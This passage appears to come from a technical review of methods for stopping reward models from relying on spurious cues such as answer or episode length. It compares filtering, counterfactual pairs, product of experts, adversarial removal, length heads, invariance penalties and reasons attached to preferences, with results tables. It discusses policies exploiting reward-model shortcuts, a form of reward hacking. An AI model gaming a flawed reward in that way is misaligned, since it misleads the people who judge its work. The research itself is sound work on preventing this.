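The hard examples included many errors. The researchers trained a detector on deliberately mislabeled examples, then checked by hand 50 real ones that it flagged and 50 that it didn't. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. When trajectories are ordered automatically, though, a correctly labeled pair can also be hard for a reward model because the cue favors the wrong trajectory. In the 1,000-pair example, the model's preference differed from the label on 170 of the 220 conflicting pairs. If 100 of the 220 labels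 are wrong, at least 70 of those 170 pairs are correctly labeled, and they are the ones needed to correct the model. A low probability doesn't distinguish mislabeled pairs from correctly labeled ones, so someone has to examine a sample.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) filtered training data by explicit patterns instead of a model's predictions. They looked for phrases of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that usually appear with one label. In SNLI, for example, 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions. They removed every training example containing a phrase that appeared with one label in more than a set share of cases, and compared the remaining data with random subsets of equal size. They classed test examples as easy if all such phrases pointed to the right label, and as hard if all pointed to a wrong one.

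| Threshold | Data kept | Selection | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| 80% | 67.4% | Filtered | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| 80% | 67.4% | Random | 86.9% | 97.3% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 4.0% | Filtered | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| 50% | 4.0% | Random | 76.8% | 94.6% | 48.9% |

The mild filter improved results on the 327 hard examples by 2.7 points over the full dataset, or about nine examples. The strict filter nearly closed the gap between easy and hard examples, but mostly by making the model worse on the easy ones.

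Gururangan and colleagues worried that removing contradictions with the word "no" would make "no" a sign of the other labels. Liu, Zheng and colleagues reply that they mainly remove longer phrases, such as "There are no", so many other uses of the word remain. This makes the problem less likely, but they did not search the filtered data for new artifacts.

### Adding pairs that break the correlation

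Kaushik and colleagues also used their rewritten reviews as training data. Words such as "horror" were more common in negative reviews, but workers usually left them in when making a review positive, so these words no longer predicted a review's sentiment. The table compares training sets of 3,400 reviews.

| Model | Training data | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
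| Linear classifier | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear classifier | Half rewritten | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | Half rewritten | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Accuracy on original reviews fell by less than two points, and BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 85.3% to 89.4%. In natural language inference, adding rewritten examples lowered a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 69% to 44%. Part of that drop came from using less data, since the model scored 60% when trained on the same number of examples (8,300), all of them originals.

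Each rewrite cost $0.65, and rewriting a review took about five minutes. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits also produce simplistic changes. They used a language model to make looser edits, which improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and other kinds.

Text reward models can be trained on new pairs made from existing answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts with 700,000 pairs from eight public preference datasets and combines each prompt's two answers with four written for two other prompts. Each relevant answer is preferred to each of the four irrelevant ones, which gives eight new pairs, and the six pairs of irrelevant answers count as ties. An irrelevant answer can be just as long and well formatted as a relevant one, so length and formatting no longer guarantee that an answer is preferred.

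Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful. The researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, counting a tie as 0.5. This left 2.4 million pairs, including the originals. The researchers then used each reward model to choose training pairs for a policy.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
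| Accuracy on RewardBench | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy on its difficult chat questions | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Accuracy on its reasoning questions | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Policy's win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Policy's win rate, unadjusted | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The policy's length-adjusted win rate rose a lot, but its unadjusted win rate rose by only two points. Excluding ties made little difference (51.7% instead of 52.5%).

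A reward model could still favor length after training on these pairs. If it first checked relevance and then picked the longer of two relevant answers, it would order every added pair correctly. The proposition in *RRM* that this training removes any effect of such artifacts on the preference is therefore too strong. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses similar ties along with pairs in which a language model has changed the quality of an answer. It says the ties train the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, but such a model could still prefer bullet points among relevant answers.

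*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead adds training answers designed to fool the reward model. It reports that this made the rewards more robust and improved the policies trained on them. It also reports that *RRM*'s method was effective.

For trajectories, such additions include the no-op games added to D-REX and Bayesian REX and the rewound videos in ReWiND. A simulator can also produce ties, which are pairs of equally good trajectories. For a tie, the ranking loss becomes −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P), which is smallest when the two returns are equal. In the cup example, waiting 100 steps before an equally good delivery raised the learned return by 6 points. Labeled as a tie, this pair has a loss of 3.0, against a minimum of 0.69, so training would push the reward for waiting towards zero.

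Editing examples can introduce new artifacts. BERT distinguished Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time. These artifacts did no harm because the rewritten reviews were as often positive as negative. For the same reason, edited trajectories should appear among both the higher-ranked and the lower-ranked examples.

### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation without also removing what the model is supposed to learn. In their example, the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the data are balanced for single words. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing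 the two-word combinations would prevent this, but each combination would then appear equally often with both labels, so the model would have nothing to learn.

Trajectories can also combine cues in many ways. Ten cues that each favor either the winner or the loser have 1,024 possible combinations, so 1,000 pairs would provide about one pair per combination. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models for text on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit, and concludes that such exploits have a multidimensional structure inside the model rather than depending on isolated surface cues. This may also be why balancing length had so little effect on RLCD's reward model.

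Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth keeping as defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should assume so unless the context suggests otherwise. Episode length is a similarly useful cue in Hopper, where a short episode usually means a fall. A reward model trained only on pairs of equal length might learn little about falling.

These are good arguments against balancing everything, but they don't rule out balancing a few chosen cues. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that removing some spurious correlations improves generalization, as the HANS results confirm. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which a model shouldn't use even as defaults. A spurious cue in a reward is similar, because a person has already decided that it shouldn't affect the score. Balancing length is therefore reasonable for the robot with the cup, but not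 for Hopper.

One recommended alternative is to let models abstain when the evidence is weak. Similarly, an ordering rule can leave doubtful pairs unranked, as D-REX did for trajectories with similar noise levels.

### Changing the ordering rule

New pairs take little effort to produce when a rule orders them. If the shorter trajectory ranks higher in 22% of pairs, the developer can generate about 2,270 pairs to get 500 of that kind, then combine them with 500 in which the longer trajectory ranks higher. This avoids losing data, but the new pairs have the same rate of wrong labels as the old ones.

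The developer could also change the rule so that the cue never arises, though this is a proposal rather than an established remedy. For example, the developer could compare only rollouts of equal length at different noise levels. T-REX's time-ordered Hopper trajectories, all 1,000 steps long, are a partial precedent, but the experiment didn't compare them with trajectories of unequal length.

Selecting pairs of equal length after the runs have been generated can leave pairs that are ranked wrongly. Suppose that runs with little noise last 800 steps on average and runs with a lot of noise last 300. If both runs in a pair last 500 steps, the less noisy run was unusually poor and the noisier one unusually lucky. The noisier run may well be the better of the two, but the rule ranks it lower.

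Restarting the simulator from a saved state avoids this selection. The developer runs the policy from that state for 50 steps without noise, then again from the same state for 50 steps with half of its actions replaced at random. Both excerpts then have the same length, starting time, layout and initial score, so none of these can predict the rank. If the robot falls before step 50, the simulation should continue with the robot on the ground, so that the pair still contains evidence that falling is bad.

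The jitter caused by random actions would still be visible, and a reward model could learn to penalize it instead of poor performance. Adding other disturbances, such as repeated or delayed actions, would make the visible effects of any one disturbance a less reliable cue. Short excerpts also leave out the delayed consequences of mistakes, so the developer would need some longer ones.

For text, a developer can similarly sample several answers from each model or prompt and compare those closest in length and format. Liu, Xiong and colleagues mention matching artifacts in this way as future work. Any redesigned rule can introduce new cues, so the developer should repeat the earlier tests on the pairs the new rule produces.

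## Removing a cue through the training objective

A developer can also leave the training pairs unchanged and change the loss so that the reward model gains little by using the cue. Most of these methods come from language research. None of the studies below ranked trajectories by noise level or time, so they give only indirect evidence about such data.

### Training alongside a cue-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed almost the same method. They first train a cue-only model, whose only input is the suspected cue, such as length. They then freeze it, add its scores to the main model's, and train the main model using the loss on the combined prediction. Because the cue-only model already captures what the cue can predict, the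 main model reduces the loss mainly by learning from other information. After training, they discard the cue-only model.

This is a product of experts, because adding the scores amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the result. For a pair in which B ranks above A, write C(A) and C(B) for the cue-only model's scores. The probability that B wins is then

P = σ(R(B) − R(A) + C(B) − C(A)),

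where σ is the sigmoid. The loss is still −log P, but training changes only R.

Adding the two gaps is correct if length and the rest of the trajectory are independent once the winner is known. Suppose length alone gives B a 0.78 probability of winning, or odds of 3.5 to 1, and everything else gives B a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives about 14 to 1, a probability of 0.93.

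In the earlier 1,000 pairs, the longer trajectory ranks higher 780 times. A cue-only model that is right 78% of the time gives the longer trajectory a lead of ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27, so the winner starts with +1.27 in 780 pairs and −1.27 in the other 220. Each pair pulls on the reward gap with a strength of 1 − P. The table shows these pulls at the start of training, when the reward model gives every trajectory the same return.

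| Training | Pull per pair, longer one wins | Pull per pair, shorter one wins | Total pull towards length | Total pull against length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 390 | 110 |
| With cue-only model | 0.22 | 0.78 | 171.6 | 171.6 |

In ordinary training, the reward for length starts to grow immediately. With the cue-only model, the pulls for and against rewarding length cancel, and they can stay balanced as the reward model learns to recognize quality. Suppose the reward model scores the winner 2 points higher in 88% of pairs and 2 points lower in the rest, whether the winner is the longer or the shorter trajectory. The total pull on each side is then about 88, so the reward for length still doesn't grow.

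At the start, this has the same effect as weighting the pairs, so it magnifies labeling errors in the same way.

The method also needs pairs in which the cue predicts the wrong label. He and colleagues show that an example contributes no gradient if the cue-only model predicts its label with certainty. If the cue were length and the longer trajectory won every pair, the reward model would learn nothing.

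### Results on language tasks

Clark and colleagues used four test sets in which the cue no longer predicts the label. They made two of them by adding a token to MultiNLI that usually revealed the label. In the harder version, a second token showed whether the first was reliable, but the cue-only model didn't receive the second token. The third set contained questions about pictures, with different common answers in training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The fourth was HANS, where shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

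| Method | Planted token | Planted token, harder version | Picture questions | HANS (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 | 63.2 | 39.2 | 62.4 |
| Weighting examples | 75.4 | 69.8 | 40.1 | 69.2 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 71.9 | 39.9 | 67.9 |
| Adjustable trust | 76.3 | 75.8 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| Adjustable trust with penalty | 76.8 | 75.8 | 52.1 | 66.2 |

The independence assumption fails in the harder version. As a result, when the second token marked the first as random, the main model learned to lower the probability of the label the first token indicated, to cancel the cue-only model's contribution. It gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, although 33% would have been correct.

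The same could happen with trajectories from two tasks if length predicts rank in only one of them. The cue-only model would add 1.27 for the longer trajectory in both tasks. In the task where length is uninformative, the reward model would learn to subtract 1.27, so after training it would prefer shorter trajectories there.

Adjustable trust addresses this by multiplying the cue-only model's contribution by a non-negative number g, which the main model computes for each example. In the harder version, g was close to 0 where the token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere. But the main model can set g to 0 everywhere and learn the cue itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the cue-only model's contribution large. They chose its strength using the test data, so the last row of the table overstates how well the method works.

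On HANS, weighting the examples worked best for BERT, though results varied a lot between runs. He et al. reported larger gains there, using a cue-only model based on word overlap. For sentence pairs in which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 7.8 to 70.9 on plain word overlap. On the two narrower shortcuts, it rose from 0.4 to 41.2 and from 11.9 to 61.0. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

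However, a cue-only model that received just the hypothesis, and so couldn't measure overlap, raised the first of these scores even further, to 79.8. Some of the gain evidently came from something other than removing the overlap cue.

### Product of experts in a reward model

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to text reward models trained on human preferences. Its weak model has 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the large model, and a higher learning rate. Random noise added to the weak model's word representations blurs the meaning but leaves the length unchanged, and the model doesn't receive length as a separate input. The two models train together, and then only the large one supplies rewards.

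The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. In one comparison, the policy's average output length was 513 before reinforcement learning, 689 after it with an ordinary reward and 586 after it with the new reward. Human judges gave the new policy a win rate of 57% over the ordinary one, counting ties as half a win.

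The weak model may have learned more than length. At the largest size tested, it ordered 66.7% of test pairs correctly, almost as many as the main model (67.5%). If it learned some of what makes an answer good, the method would also have discouraged the main model from learning that.

### Hiding the cue from an adversary

Adversarial removal trains a network to remove a cue from its internal features. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the cue from these features, and reversing the sign of its gradient trains the main network to make that prediction fail. For a reward model, the adversary could learn to predict which of two trajectories is longer.

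Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tested this on a model that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. They trained an adversary to predict the label from the hypothesis features alone. The adversary failed, as intended, and the main model's accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But when the researchers froze the features and trained a new classifier on them, it did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the training had made the first adversary fail without removing the information from the features.

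Another version replaced some premises with random ones and penalized the model for still predicting the original label. This removed more of the bias, but accuracy on SNLI fell to 78.3%. Accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6% on the hard examples, where removing artifacts should help most.

A developer who uses an adversary should therefore train a new network to predict the cue from the frozen features before concluding that the cue is gone. Finding the cue in the features doesn't prove that the reward uses it, since the final layer may ignore it. Comparing the scores of a contrast pair tests more directly whether the reward uses the cue.

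### Separate outputs for length and content

*ODIN* (2024) trains a text reward model with two output heads, one for quality and one for length. The ranking loss applies to the sum of their scores. A second loss term penalizes correlation between the quality score and the number of tokens, and rewards correlation between the length score and the number of tokens. A third term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. The policy then trains on the quality head alone.

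The training data were about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's tau) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
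| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation nearly vanished, and accuracy fell by only one point. But the quality head was still right far more often when the longer answer was better, and it did worse than chance when the shorter answer was better. Some of this gap may be legitimate, if longer answers were often better for reasons visible in their content.

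Pooling answers to different questions can also hide a preference for length. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one question score 0.5 and 1.5, and answers of 300 and 400 words to another score 0 and 1. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each question scores higher. A developer should also check the correlation among answers to the same question.

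GPT-4 also scored policies trained on the quality head higher than the alternatives at the same average length, for answers of 210 tokens or more. The alternatives included an explicit length penalty and had received more tuning. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the policies trained on the quality head.

A penalty proportional to length treats each extra word as having the same effect on the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to fit the relation between length and reward, which may be curved. The paper reports improvements in choosing the best of several answers and in training with DPO.

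When the reward is summed over steps, the natural length head is a constant c times the number of steps. Removing this head would not be enough, because the quality head could still give every state a small positive reward. The correlation penalty would have to prevent that.

### Agreement across several sources

A cue may be more reliable in some of a developer's data sources than in others. Suppose the longer trajectory is ranked higher in 90% of pairs from one simulator and 60% from another, while the trajectory with better behavior is ranked higher in 80% of pairs from both. If each feature records only which trajectory is longer or better behaved, the best weight for length alone is ln 9 = 2.20 in the first simulator and ln 1.5 = 0.41 in the second. The best weight for behavior alone is ln 4 = 1.39 in both.

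Invariant risk minimization turns this difference into a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by 1 and measures how steeply the loss changes with that multiplier in each source. The penalty is the square of this slope. Unlike a reward based on length, a reward based on quality can have a slope of zero in both simulators.

The penalty doesn't help if the cue is equally reliable everywhere. If noise shortens episodes the same way in every simulator, episode length looks as stable as quality.

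In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied the penalty to unranked demonstrations. For each simulated robot, they recorded ten trajectories from trained policies with random disturbances added to some actions. They learned a reward by adversarial training, then used it to train a new policy on a robot with altered body mass. The table gives true returns for one of the three learning algorithms they tried, averaged over five training seeds. The smoothness penalty is a common alternative that does not use the separate sources.

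| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

On Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty accounted for most or all of the gain, so much of the benefit there may come from regularization in general. Ovinnikov and colleagues also tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each robot, and they name this dependence on tuning as the method's main limitation. Without a true reward to test against, a developer would have no obvious way to choose the strength.

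### Preferences that come with a reason

A label shows which trajectory ranks higher but not why. Hwang and colleagues proposed adding a short reason to each pair of trajectories. Their robot arm had to handle the larger of two colored cubes, so a reason could be "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the reason into a direction in the space of trajectory features. It then splits each trajectory's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder.

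Suppose the preferred trajectory gets 2 points from the part that matches the reason and 3 from the remainder, while the other trajectory gets 1 and 0. An ordinary ranking loss uses the whole gap of 4, most of which could come from color. ReCouPLe applies the ranking loss only to the gap of 1 along the reason. Its stricter version also pushes the remainders to be equal by penalizing their squared difference, which is 9 here. A looser version only encourages the gap along the reason to be larger than the gap between the remainders.

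The researchers trained both models from images on four tasks, then swapped the cubes' colors. The stricter version ordered 96% to 100% of the pairs correctly, compared with 53% to 87% for the ordinary model. When trained only on picking and pushing, the stricter version reached 71% on picking, up from 17%. With numerical input and four tasks, the gains were smaller, and accuracy on pulling fell from 91% to 86%.

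Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs provided most of the benefit. In a test with numerical input, accuracy on picking with swapped colors was 54% for an ordinary model trained on that task alone, 78% with a quarter of the reasons, and 82% with all of them.

Even when a reason names size, the network can satisfy every part of the loss without measuring it. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, for example, the network could represent redness along the direction for "larger". The conflicting colors across the training tasks prevented this. The reasons helped the model use that conflict, which was also in the ordinary model's training data.

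The simulation ranked trajectories by the size of the cube, so cube size was a correct reason for each ranking. If trajectories are ranked by added noise, the only reason the ranking provides is that one trajectory contains fewer random actions, and training on that reason would direct the reward model towards noise. The developer would have to supply a reason about the task that is true of each pair. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

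### When the cue is partly right

The main objection to all these methods is that they can discard real evidence of quality. If the training pairs are identical for a robot that has to carry a cup and one that has to stay upright, any training objective produces the same reward for both, so that reward must be wrong for at least one. He and colleagues make the same point about language data, where a model cannot perform well under a changed distribution without additional information.

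In one of their experiments, they gave the cue-only model all the words in both sentences, but not their order. The words themselves are useful evidence, so removing what they predict lowered accuracy on SNLI. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 84.7%. A simpler network fell from 85.3% to 62.6% because it also ignores word order, and so had little left to learn once the cue-only model had accounted for the words.

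One response is to apply only part of the correction. Multiplying the cue-only model's contribution by 0.5 gives the winner ±0.63 instead of ±1.27. At the start of training, the 780 pairs then push the reward towards favouring longer episodes with a total of 271, and the 220 push against it with 144. The difference of 127 is less than half of the 280 in ordinary training, but the reward can still learn some preference for longer episodes.

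The right multiplier again depends on the task. The model can't reliably learn it from the training pairs, as shown when the adjustable trust fell to zero. A developer could instead choose it using a small set of pairs that people have compared carefully, including many in which the longer trajectory is worse. This would require far fewer human judgments than ranking all the training data.

The correction is also reversible, because a developer who keeps the length head or the cue-only model can add its output back to the reward with a chosen weight. For the robot that must stay upright, this could restore a survival bonus whose size the developer sets explicitly.

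### Cues that nobody has named

Methods that need a list of cues can't correct for cues missing from it, but a rough guess is sometimes enough. He et al. planted label words at the start of SNLI hypotheses and gave their cue-only model the whole hypothesis, as if they knew only that the problem was somewhere in that sentence. When the planted word matched the label in 90% of the training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data where the planted words were random, while the corrected models lost at most about 5.

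Shen and colleagues' method goes further by not specifying the cue. Its weak model is small and receives noisy input, so it favors simple patterns of any kind. The method assumes that easily learned patterns are spurious. On HalfCheetah, forward speed is easy to learn but makes up most of the true reward, so a weak model would probably learn it and discourage the main model from learning it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* specifies the qualities that should matter instead of the spurious cues. It assumes that only a few qualities determine the true reward, while the spurious features are numerous and unknown. A language model lists the qualities to edit, such as factuality. An edit for clarity may also change the length, so the method pairs some of the original and edited answers with an unrelated question and labels them as tied.

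The method, called Crome, raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These gains don't show which spurious cues it removed. Crome also still relies on outside knowledge, which comes from the language model's list of qualities.

For the robot with the cup, specifying that the cup must reach the shelf without spilling is easier than listing every feature that shouldn't matter. But the developer would also need a way to produce both trajectories that meet this requirement and trajectories that don't, and to label them correctly.
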